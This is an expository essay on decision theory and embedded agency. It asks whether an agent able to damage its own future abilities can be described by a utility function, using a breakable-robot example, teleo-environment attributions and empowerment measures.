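# Whether agents that can damage their own future abilities can be described by a utility function

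## Agents, utility functions and the possibility of self-damage

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use it to summarise how an agent chooses. They describe the agent as picking the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program.

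An embedded agent is part of its environment, so events there, including its own actions, can alter it. Real agents are embedded, but the usual mathematics treats an agent as separate from what it acts on. A robot's arm, for example, can reach the robot's own metal and circuits, and some of the robot's actions will leave it unable to take others. An agent's ability is what it could still bring about from its present condition, and self-damage is any action that lowers that ability, whether or not the agent intends this.

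Can a utility function still summarise the behaviour of an agent that can damage its own future abilities? The ability thesis is a narrower claim, that an embedded agent acts as if it were maximising a function of its own future abilities. If the thesis is right, an observer who knows this function can predict what the agent will do from the abilities each action would leave it with, without knowing anything else about its goals.

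### The standard picture

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set out the usual model in a general form. At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment then returns an observation from another finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives exactly one action for every possible history, including histories the agent will never meet, so policies in this model are deterministic. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let the policy give a probability for each action, which also covers agents that choose actions at random.

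Grading a policy takes two more ingredients. A belief gives the probability of each next observation, for every history and action. A utility function scores histories. In the model of Everitt and colleagues every step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the utility of a whole history is the sum over all steps, with each step counting for a little less than the one before. If γ is that discount factor, the value of taking action a after history h is

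Q(h, a) = E[ u(h, a, e) + γ · V(h, a, e) ]

where e is the observation that follows, E is the average over what e might be, and V is the value of carrying on with the policy from there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, is the special case where the reward arrives as part of the observation and the utility is simply that reward.

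The outcomes in this model are histories, while other writers attach utilities to states of the world or to prizes. A function over histories can assign utility to the acts themselves, whereas a function over final states assigns the same utility to any two histories that end in the same state.

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the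 same, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it at home. The sizes of the gaps between utilities can therefore affect which act is best, and a theory of utility has to explain where those gaps come from.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known explanation of the gaps between utilities. They derived the gaps from preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility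 3/4.

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. It assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
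- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent ranks lotteries by the function's expected value. The only changes to the function that preserve this property are positive linear transformations, which multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

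The theorem does exclude some preferences. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 chances of $2,400 and 1 chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The two decisions differ only in 66 tickets that pay the same under either option ($2,400 each in the first decision, nothing in the second), so Independence rules out this pair of preferences, and no utility function over the dollar prizes fits them. A theorist can make one fit by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a worse prize than plain nothing. So how much a utility function can fit depends heavily on what counts as an outcome.

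The theorem is of limited use for agents that can break themselves, for two reasons. First, it assumes a complete ranking of lotteries, most of which the agent will never face, and someone who can only watch a robot's behaviour does not have such a ranking. Second, it concerns a single ranking. The theorem can treat being broken as a prize like any other, but it does not cover an agent whose preferences change after it receives the prize.

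### Built-in and attributed utility

Some programs contain an explicit utility function. For example, a chess program may compute a score for each position it could reach and choose the move with the highest score, and a programmer can find and edit the code that computes the score. Utility attribution, by contrast, is an observer's description of a system as maximising the expected value of some utility function under some beliefs. It can be a good description whether or not the system contains code that computes such a function.

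Orseau and colleagues illustrate the second sense with three cases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a system by its physics from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone could be said to want to reach the ground, but Newton's laws are a better explanation because they also account for the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third case is AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that proposes moves in Go and can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the statement that it wants to win at Go is very short.

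An agent may also have a built-in utility function that is not the one that best describes its behavior. If a chess program has a sound scoring function but a bug in the code that searches for moves, the best summary of its play may be a utility function that its programmer never wrote.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study how goals can be attributed to a system from its behaviour alone. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs and asks whether those responses are optimal for some goal in some environment. This is the environment the theorist supposes the system believes in, which may differ from the real one. A description of the system's internal mechanism and a description in terms of goals can then both be correct explanations of the same behaviour.

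This differs from the setting of von Neumann and Morgenstern because the theorist starts from behaviour rather than preferences. Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices requires already knowing its beliefs, and vice versa. The classical utility function is unique up to scale, but here several very different attributions can fit the same system. Since every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function, the mere fact that an attribution exists is weak evidence about the system.

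Philosophers have raised a related objection to reading too much into the classical theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg all point out that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. A theorist who can represent someone as having coherent beliefs and maximising expected utility can also represent that person as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximise it.

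The distinction matters in practice when an agent can damage itself. A built-in utility function is part of the machine, so the machine can destroy it along with its other parts. An attributed utility function belongs to an observer's description of the machine, which can cover its behaviour both before and after the damage.

### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing that happens in the game, even his character losing an arm, can injure him or change his controller.

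Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so whatever can alter a wire or a rock can alter her too. She can improve herself, but can also change herself in ways she would not have wanted.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their main formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers. An embedded agent, by contrast, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and has parts similar to those of its surroundings.

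Even the idea of choosing is unclear for Emmy. To choose by expected utility, she must compare the action she takes with actions she does not take. If she understands her own workings well enough to be certain that she will not take some action, that action has probability zero, and the probability of any result given that action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This problem arises when an agent reasons about itself. An observer who only describes the agent can still ask what each action would have led to, at least in simple cases.

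Damage raises a separate difficulty because in the standard model, as Everitt and colleagues note, actions affect only the environment, and they affect the agent only indirectly, through what it later observes. A physical agent can usually find a way to damage its own internals. One of their examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer system. In their alternative model, every action has two components, an action on the world and a selection of the policy that will choose the next action. The rover's collision therefore selects a new policy, even though nobody chose it deliberately.

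Losing a wheel and damaging a computer are different problems for the standard picture. A rover without its wheel has fewer things it can do. The theorist can accommodate that by moving the boundary: count the wheel as part of the environment, let the rover go on sending the command to turn it, and let the command have no effect. The set of commands is then the same as before. Damage to the computer resists this treatment because it strikes the rule that turns histories into commands, and the standard picture holds that rule fixed. (Ordinary learning is no exception. A learning program may come to act differently in the same situation, but it follows one policy throughout, because a policy takes the whole history as its input.)

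An observer can partly get around even this by recording what the whole machine would do after every history, including collisions, and calling that record the policy. The policy then never changes, though it includes odd behaviour after a crash. But the observer must first decide what counts as an action of the machine, and without clean channels between Emmy and her world, there may be more than one reasonable way to decide.

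According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent damaged or destroyed by its environment "will be less able to maximize its utility function". This is plainly true for most goals. It accounts for much of the appeal of the ability thesis, since an agent would seem better able to pursue any goal if it is undamaged.

### The breakable robot

A small example, constructed for illustration, makes these ideas concrete. A robot runs for three time steps and starts out intact. While intact it can WORK, REST or BREAK. BREAK damages it for good, and once broken it can only REST. Each step of WORK earns 1 and everything else earns 0, with no discounting. Chance plays no part, and the robot can always tell whether it is intact, so its actions alone determine the history. There are fifteen possible histories:

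| When the robot breaks | Possible histories | Most it can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 3 |
| Step 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy has to specify more than one of these rows. The robot can be intact in seven situations: one at the first step, two at the second (after WORK or after REST) and four at the third. With three options in each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies. Many of them produce the same history and differ only in what the robot would do in situations it never reaches.

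If utility is total earnings, WORK as a first move is worth 3, because the robot earns 1 immediately and can still earn 2 more. REST is worth 2 and BREAK is worth 0. At the third step, REST and BREAK both earn 0, and there is no later step in which the damage could reduce earnings. The two actions therefore have equal utility at that step, even though only BREAK leaves the robot broken.

BREAK might burn out the robot's motor or wipe its program. In Alexei's terms, the first is a fault in the controller and the second is a fault in the player, but either way an observer sees the robot rest from then on.

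Suppose the robot chooses BREAK at the first step. Earnings do not explain this choice, since any other first move would have left the robot able to earn something. Is there another way to assign numbers to the fifteen histories that makes this choice the best one? And is there one that depends only on what the robot will still be able to do, on some reasonable measure of ability?

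## Why some utility function fits almost any behaviour

A utility function that assigns 1 to the history BREAK, REST, REST and 0 to the other fourteen histories makes BREAK the robot's best first move. Starting with BREAK guarantees a utility of 1, because a broken robot can only rest, while any other first move guarantees 0.

The same recipe works for any policy that picks one definite action after every history. Take the policy and define

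u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy takes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives an agent 1, the highest possible score, only if its actions match the policy. An agent that follows the policy then gets 1 whatever the environment does. This utility function is called trivial because it fits the policy only by rewarding exactly the actions the policy takes. It fits even a policy that damages the agent, because the score depends on whether the agent follows the policy, not on what the policy does to the agent. It is useless for prediction, since an observer must already know the policy to write the function down.

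As it stands, the recipe leaves most of the robot's policy open. If the robot starts with BREAK, it never reaches the other six situations in which it could have been intact. If it starts with WORK or REST, every history earns 0, so all ways of carrying on are equally good. All 3⁶ = 729 policies that start with BREAK are therefore optimal. To single out one of them, an observer can instead give the robot 1 for each step at which it does what the chosen policy does in that situation. Any departure then loses the robot 1 that it cannot win back, even in situations that arise only after an earlier departure. The chosen policy is therefore the only one of the 2,187 policies that is optimal for this second function.

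The research group AI Impacts makes the same point in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history of behaviour above every other. The researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue against inferring goals from utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarises his premises as that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument as technically sound, but holds that Shah misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour. *Consequentialists* argues that even every physical object maximises some utility function, because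 the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require utility functions to be simple, though a theorist can add that requirement by penalising complexity.

### Attributing a belief and a goal together

The trivial construction takes the environment as given and adjusts only the utilities. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let the theorist choose the environment too. They represent the system as a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer, which gives the probabilities for the next output, and so on. This definition refers to itself, so they make it rigorous with coinduction, a method for reasoning about objects that unfold without end.

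The breakable robot is easy to describe as a transducer if it runs forever rather than for three steps. The robot that breaks itself at once is a transducer that outputs BREAK with probability 1. It then turns into a transducer that outputs REST with probability 1 and never changes again. Self-damage is therefore an ordinary transition between transducers, like learning. A transducer represents only outward behaviour, so the same transducer describes a robot with a burnt-out motor and one with a wiped program.

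The attributed belief and goal form a second transducer, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. It takes the agent's actions as inputs and returns observations. It also returns a signal at each step for success or no success, which the agent does not observe. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. That probability, S, satisfies

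S = P(success now) + P(no success now) × S′,

where S′ is the probability of success at some later step, given no success now. If the chance of success is 3/4 at every step regardless of what came before, S is 3/4 after one step and 15/16 after two, and it approaches 1. A second success adds nothing. This differs from the sum of discounted utilities in the standard model, where every later reward still counts for something.

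A single teleo-environment represents both what the agent believes and what it wants, and the two are hard to separate. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, but they usually take the environment as known. McGregor and colleagues let the theorist choose the environment too, so we would expect even more behaviour to have an interpretation.

### Which policies a goal can single out

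Every system has at least one interpretation, though it may be trivial. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, every policy has a success probability of 0, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore interpret any machine as doing the best it can in a hopeless situation.

It is more informative to ask when a policy is the only optimal one, because then the attributed belief and goal are enough to predict the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can be the only optimal one, for some belief and goal, exactly when it is deterministic.

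One half of the proof shows that a random policy is never the only optimal one. Suppose a robot chooses BREAK with probability 0.3 and WORK with probability 0.7 at its first step, then acts deterministically. In any teleo-environment, its success probability is 0.3 times that of a robot that always starts with BREAK plus 0.7 times that of one that always starts with WORK. This weighted average cannot be higher than both success probabilities, so at least one of the two deterministic robots does at least as well as the random one.

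For the other half, McGregor and colleagues build a testing environment around the given deterministic policy. At each step, the environment returns a random observation and, if the agent has followed the policy exactly so far, also returns success with probability 3/4. After the agent's first departure from the policy, the environment turns into the doom environment. An agent that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. An agent that departs at the first step has one chance of success, with probability 3/4, because the signal for a step arrives together with the action and cannot depend on it. An agent that first departs at the second step succeeds with probability 15/16. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4.

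So there is a teleo-environment for which the self-breaking robot's policy is the only optimal one. In that teleo-environment, the robot believes it will lose any further chance of success unless it breaks itself and then rests. This is the trivial utility function again, except that the requirement to follow the policy exactly is now in the robot's beliefs about the world instead of its goal.

McGregor and colleagues prove that an attribution can single out a complete policy only if the environment gives every possible observation some positive probability along the path the optimal agent takes. Otherwise, two policies that differed only in their response to an impossible observation would tie. Suppose the robot has a sensor that can read "intact" or "broken". An attribution that singles out its policy must then include the belief that the sensor might read "intact" just after BREAK. For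 a similar reason, the agent can never reach a point where it must already have succeeded, because anything it did after that would be equally good.

McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every deterministic machine is uniquely optimal for something, so an observer cannot identify systems with goals by checking whether their behaviour is optimal. They regard this as a challenge for work such as that of Orseau and colleagues, who try to tell agents from mere devices by their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues also concede that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that it must act exactly as it does. Their framework determines which attributions are consistent with the behaviour but does not rank them.

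### How the attributed beliefs change

McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can update an attribution at each step instead of inventing a new one. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any exchange of actions and observations, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, with one added assumption. It assumes that success has not yet occurred, even though the agent cannot see the success signal and may already have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this update value-laden filtering.

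They explain it with an example. At the first step, an agent either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell X from Y. To succeed at the second step, it needs action A in X and action B in Y. If the right action always works, the options at the second step are as follows.

| Action | In X (probability 0.9) | In Y (probability 0.1) | Chance of at least one success |
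|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds a second time | Never succeeds | 0.9 |
| B | Has already succeeded | Succeeds for the first time | 1 |

The agent should choose B, although it is probably in X. An observer who updated the belief attributed to the agent in the ordinary way would assign probability 0.9 to X, treat the second step as a new attempt to succeed, and wrongly expect A. An observer who uses value-laden filtering assumes that the first step failed, which leaves only Y, and correctly expects B.

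The companion paper has a version with exact probabilities. An environment rewards action 0 until the first success and action 1 after that. An agent that always chooses 0 is optimal in this environment. But if the observer updates on the first step in the ordinary way, the result is a mixture of two environments. In that mixture, always choosing 0 succeeds with probability 13/16 and always choosing 1 with probability 15/16, so the same behaviour now looks like a mistake.

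The observer can instead assume that the agent updates its beliefs in the ordinary way, and attribute a different goal to it. McGregor and colleagues define a truncated version of any teleo-environment, with the same observations but no success signals after the first. Every policy has the same success probability in the truncated version as in the original. In the example, the agent can then gain nothing more in X, so it still chooses B even if it assigns X a probability of 0.9. Two observers could therefore agree on everything the agent will do but disagree about whether it updates its beliefs correctly.

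Applying the theorem to the breakable robot requires care about which policies to compare, because the set of all policies includes one that chooses BREAK and then WORK, which the robot could not carry out. The theorem also holds for a restricted class of policies if, whenever two policies in the class could both produce some history, the class also contains the policy that follows one of them but switches to the other if that history occurs. The policies that rest forever after BREAK meet this condition, since combining two of them in this way gives another such policy.

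The observer therefore does not need to suppose that the robot's goal changed when it broke. But a broken robot has only one policy available, which is optimal for any goal, so attributing the original goal to the robot no longer explains its behaviour.

### When memory is limited

Limits on memory can break the link between one step and the next. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to turn off at the second. He has no memory, so at each exit he does not know whether he has already passed any. His only possible policies are to continue with some fixed probability p at every exit.

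To succeed, he must continue once and then turn off, which happens with probability p(1 − p). This is greatest at p = 1/2, where he succeeds a quarter of the time. If he always continues or always turns off, he never succeeds. So the only optimal policy within this class is random, and the theorem linking unique optimality to determinism fails. The proof that worked for the robot with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 does not apply here, because a driver without memory cannot toss a coin once and stick to the result.

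Updating also fails. Once the driver has passed the first exit, he succeeds in the updated teleo-environment if he turns off now. A driver who turned off with probability 0.9 would do better there than the actual driver, who still turns off with probability 1/2. An observer can correctly describe him at the start as doing his best to reach the second exit, but updating that description by value-laden filtering makes it incorrect after he passes the first exit. The driver's class of policies does not meet the condition about switching, because "continue at the first exit, then turn off" requires remembering the first exit.

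This can also happen when an agent has memory and its best policy is not random, as an example from McGregor and colleagues shows. An agent must begin with one special action and then keep copying whatever it last observed. There are n possible observations and the agent has n memory states, so it has no state to spare for the special action. Its best policy is to give up copying one of the observations. After the first step, this is no longer the best use of its memory, and a policy that copied every observation, with only a tiny chance of the special action, would do better.

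When an agent damages itself, whether the observer can keep updating the same attribution depends on what the damage destroys. A robot that burns out its motor loses actions, but the observer can still update the attribution. If a robot wipes its memory and keeps moving, it is in the same position as the driver, and an attribution that fitted it before the damage is not generally guaranteed to update into one that fits it afterwards.

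### Restricting what the utility can depend on

Some utility function fits almost any behaviour only because we are free to choose what utility depends on. For example, no utility function over dollar prizes fits the Allais choices. But if the person makes the two choices on different days, letting utility depend on the day as well as the money is enough to fit them. A cautious function on Monday and a bolder one on Tuesday would do it, and any other pair of choices could be fitted the same way.

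A utility function constrains behaviour only where the same outcome comes up in more than one choice. Even a function of money alone permits almost anything if every option involves a different sum, because a person may assign whatever utilities she likes to £1, £1.01 and £1.02. The Allais choices are a problem for such a function because the same three prizes appear in both choices. Histories are the opposite extreme, because they only get longer and an agent never faces the same one twice. A utility function over histories can therefore fit each choice separately.

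A theorist can restrict the utility function's domain by drawing a boundary around the agent and sorting what happens into four types: environment states, internal states, actions and observations. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its internal state, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation that changes its internal state. The utility at each step may depend on one or more of the four.

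| What the utility depends on | An agent of this type |
|---|---|
| Environment states | A machine that wants as many paperclips in the world as possible |
| Internal states | A machine that would wire up its own brain to produce a favoured state |
| Observations | A machine that would be content with a convincing virtual reality |
| Actions | A machine that values twitching for its own sake |

Behaviour can apparently rule out some of these utility functions. Suppose an agent's environment is a single light switch, and the agent flips it at every step although it could leave it alone. If its utility depended only on the position of the switch, it would move the switch to the better position and leave it there. So its utility must depend on something else, such as the act of flipping. The same argument applies to any loop. If an agent keeps passing through the same series of internal states,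 and could have stayed in any of them, its utility cannot depend on internal states alone, because then it would have stayed in the best one. An agent that varies its actions cannot have a utility that depends on actions alone, because then it would repeat its favourite action forever.

These arguments work only if the utility of a switch position doesn't depend on the step number. If it does, "on" can be better at odd steps and "off" at even ones, and flipping at every step is then optimal. The step number plays the same role here as the day of the week did in the Allais case.

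A more basic objection is that a constant utility function makes all behaviour optimal. If both positions of the switch have utility 0, the agent loses nothing by flipping it forever. The constant utility function is the counterpart of the doom environment. Watching the agent can't rule it out, because observed behaviour doesn't show which other policies the agent would count as optimal. If an observer knew that the agent counted even one policy as inferior, that would show that the utility is not constant.

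One reply is to assume that no two trajectories have the same utility. The loop arguments then work, and for the switch it is enough to assume that the two positions have different utilities. A weaker reply is that exact ties are very unlikely, because two utilities drawn at random from a continuous range are equal with probability zero. This is not very convincing, since nobody draws an agent's utilities at random, and many people do not care at all whether a particular light is on.

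That assumption is plausible for a complicated utility function over a small domain, such as a short list of actions or observations. It is much less plausible for a simple function over states of the world. For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips is indifferent between the many possible worlds with the same number of them. The assumption must also be about the type of trajectory that the utility depends on. WORK and REST both leave the breakable robot intact, so a utility function that depends only on the robot's condition must give three steps of work the same total as three steps of rest.

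The example of the breakable robot shows how much behaviour can be ruled out by restricting the utility function's domain. Suppose the robot's utility at each step depends only on its condition at the end of that step, with x for intact and y for broken, and its total utility is the sum over the three steps.

| When the robot breaks | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3y |
| Step 2 | x + 2y |
| Step 3 | 2x + y |
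| Never | 3x |

If y is greater than x, the robot should break itself at once, and if x is greater than y, it should never do so. A robot that works for one step and then breaks itself does neither, so the only function of this type that fits it is the constant one, where x equals y. But a utility function over whole histories can fit this robot as easily as it fits any other.

The loop arguments are of little use for permanent damage. A broken robot never becomes intact again, so no loop contains the choice to break. The argument about varied actions assumes that the same actions stay available, but self-damage removes some of them. Suppose BREAK has utility 2, REST has 1 and WORK has 0, with each step counting for slightly less than the one before. The robot does best by choosing BREAK and then REST for the remaining two steps. Its actions vary even though its utility depends only on actions,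 because it can't perform BREAK again after the first step.

Even where the types differ in principle, they are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation of a happier life. The natural explanation is that she cares about the state of the world and not just about what she observes. A utility function over observations looks more contrived, but it fits her behaviour equally well if it gives a very low score to the observation of stepping into the simulator.

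A utility function can restrict behaviour without being smooth, so allowing only smooth or simple functions of familiar quantities, such as money or lives saved, would exclude some that do. Suppose someone cares only about the denominator of her bank balance, written as a fraction in lowest terms, so that she prefers 5/9 of a pound to 3/4. In ordinary life this preference would hardly restrict what she does with her money, but it would restrict her a great deal if her only choices were between lotteries that multiply her balance by various fractions.

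Whether a class of utility functions constrains an agent depends on the agent's available actions as well as on the functions. The class can constrain the agent only if, under every function in it, those actions differ in expected utility. A constant function fails this requirement because it gives every action the same utility. Even a class that meets the requirement may still fit everything an agent does in a particular situation. The ability thesis is a similar restriction, which allows the agent's utility to depend only on its own future abilities.

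## What a utility over one's own future abilities could mean

If an agent's utility depends only on its future abilities, then two actions that leave it equally able, such as the breakable robot's WORK and REST, must have equal utility. Whether such a utility function can favour BREAK depends on how we measure ability and on whether more ability is always better.

### Three versions of the ability thesis

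Suppose a number A measures the agent's ability in each condition it could be in, and a function f turns ability into utility. The agent enters a new condition after every action, and its total utility is the sum of f(A) over these conditions. (Counting only the last condition would be no use in a run of fixed length, because no agent can do anything after the last step.) The ability thesis then comes in three strengths:

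- **Increasing version:** the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected total of f(A), where f is strictly increasing, so more ability is always better.
- **Unrestricted version:** the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected total of f(A), where f can rise, fall or do both, as long as it is not constant.
- **Own-goal version:** the agent acts as if it were maximising its ability to reach its own particular goal.

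The increasing version makes the strongest prediction. An agent that fits it will damage itself on purpose only to gain more ability at some other time. The unrestricted version also allows agents that prefer to be weak. The own-goal version needs no general measure of ability, because only the ability to reach one goal matters.

### Counting the sequences still open

The simplest measure of ability is the number of action sequences the agent could still carry out. Players of the board game Othello use a similar measure called mobility, the number of moves a player can make in a given position. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv write in *Empowerment* that the discovery of mobility was a breakthrough in Othello strategy, because a player with more moves available is better off on average.

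Let N(n) be the number of sequences open to the intact robot with n steps left. WORK and REST each leave it intact with n − 1 steps left, while BREAK leaves only one sequence, which is to rest until the end. So

N(n) = 2N(n − 1) + 1, with N(0) = 1.

This gives a working robot 3, 7 and 15 possible sequences with one, two and three steps left. A broken robot always has 1. The 15 sequences available at the start are the robot's possible histories. Starting with WORK or REST leaves 7 of them, and starting with BREAK leaves 1.

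The table gives the robot's total utility for any f, and then for two particular choices of f.

| When the robot breaks | Total utility | If f(N) = N | If f(7) = 2, f(1) = 1, f(3) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or at step 3 | f(7) + f(3) + f(1) | 11 | 3 |
| Step 2 | f(7) + 2f(1) | 9 | 4 |
| Step 1 | 3f(1) | 3 | 3 |

If f is strictly increasing, the robot should not break itself at either of the first two steps. Breaking itself at the third step makes no difference, since no steps remain. If f is decreasing, the robot should break itself at once.

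The last column fits a robot that works for one step and then breaks itself. In the previous section, a utility function that depended only on whether the robot was intact could fit this robot only by being constant. A function of the count of open sequences can fit it without being constant, because the count also shrinks as time runs out. If the robot instead ran forever and we always counted three steps ahead, it would have 15 sequences whenever it was intact and 1 whenever it was broken. The function f would then assign only two values, and the robot should again break itself either at once or never. So the unrestricted version constrains behaviour much less when the measure of ability depends on the time left.

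Counting sequences also has a weakness as a measure of ability. A second lever that did exactly what WORK does would raise the count at the start from 15 to 40 without letting the robot bring about anything new. Chance causes the opposite problem, because one action can have several results and the agent may not control which one occurs.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. They treat the agent's actions as a signal that passes through the world and reappears, perhaps garbled, in the agent's own later sensor readings. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

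Empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, and S is the sensor reading after them. I is mutual information, the average number of bits the reading reveals about the agent's actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the n actions at random. If all of an agent's hundred actions lead to the same reading, its empowerment is 0. If it can reliably produce either of two readings, its empowerment is at least 1 bit. When the actions fully determine the reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

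Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves on an infinite grid and senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A fixed box on the grid blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby. A box that the agent can see and push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control where the box ends up as well as its own position. If the agent cannot see the box, being able to push it does not increase empowerment.

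The breakable robot's empowerment therefore depends on its sensor. With three steps left:

| What the sensor shows after three steps | Intact | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot is intact | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | 0 |
| Whether it is intact, and its total earnings | log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits | 0 |
| The whole history | log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits | 0 |

A broken robot has an empowerment of 0 with any sensor. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death the same way, by assuming that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect.

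But losing a part does not always lower empowerment. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent that has eyes but lives in darkness. Its actions never affect what its eyes register, so losing the eyes would not lower its empowerment, and if sensors use up resources, evolution towards higher empowerment would remove them. If the agent could produce a flash of light, such evolution would keep the eyes, even if the flash were useless. So whether removing an eye counts as self-damage on this measure depends on the agent's surroundings.

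*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes an agent that maximises empowerment as picking the actions it expects to leave it with the most empowerment. The agent does not choose its actions at random, even though the formula for empowerment includes random choices.

In the later survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state a hypothesis close to the increasing version of the ability thesis. They suggest that evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goals, "behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". They do not make the stronger claim that organisms actually compute their empowerment, and they say that the evidence for the hypothesis is not yet conclusive. The hypothesis applies only when organisms have no specific goals, whereas the ability thesis is meant to cover agents with goals too. This difference is important because,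 as Salge and colleagues point out, a program that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state in which its empowerment would be low.

### Which choices the agent could still make

The formula for empowerment assumes that the agent is free to carry out any sequence of actions. This assumption can fail for embedded agents. For example, BREAK might wipe the robot's program without harming its motor. The robot would do nothing but rest from then on, but its empowerment would not change, because the motor could still carry out any sequence.

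Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a more general definition that helps with this. They build on work by Philippe Capdepuy, who let the agent react to what it observes along the way. Abel and colleagues also let the theorist choose any window of time for the actions and any other window for the observations. Empowerment is then

max over policies in Λ of I(actions in one window → observations in another)

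The arrow stands for directed information, which is the sum, over all observations, of how much information the actions so far provide about each new observation beyond what the earlier history already provided. Λ is the set of policies the agent could follow. Abel and colleagues note that limits on an agent's actions, computation or memory can be represented by a smaller Λ, which can only lower its empowerment.

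Wiping the program doesn't change the robot's empowerment if Λ contains every policy that the motor could carry out, but reduces it to 0 if Λ contains only the policy of resting forever. We can't always restrict Λ to the one policy the agent follows, though. A deterministic robot in a world without chance would then have an empowerment of 0 even when intact, because its actions would be certain in advance and so could carry no information. To measure how much ability a robot has lost, an observer must therefore decide which policies its machinery could have run before and after the damage.

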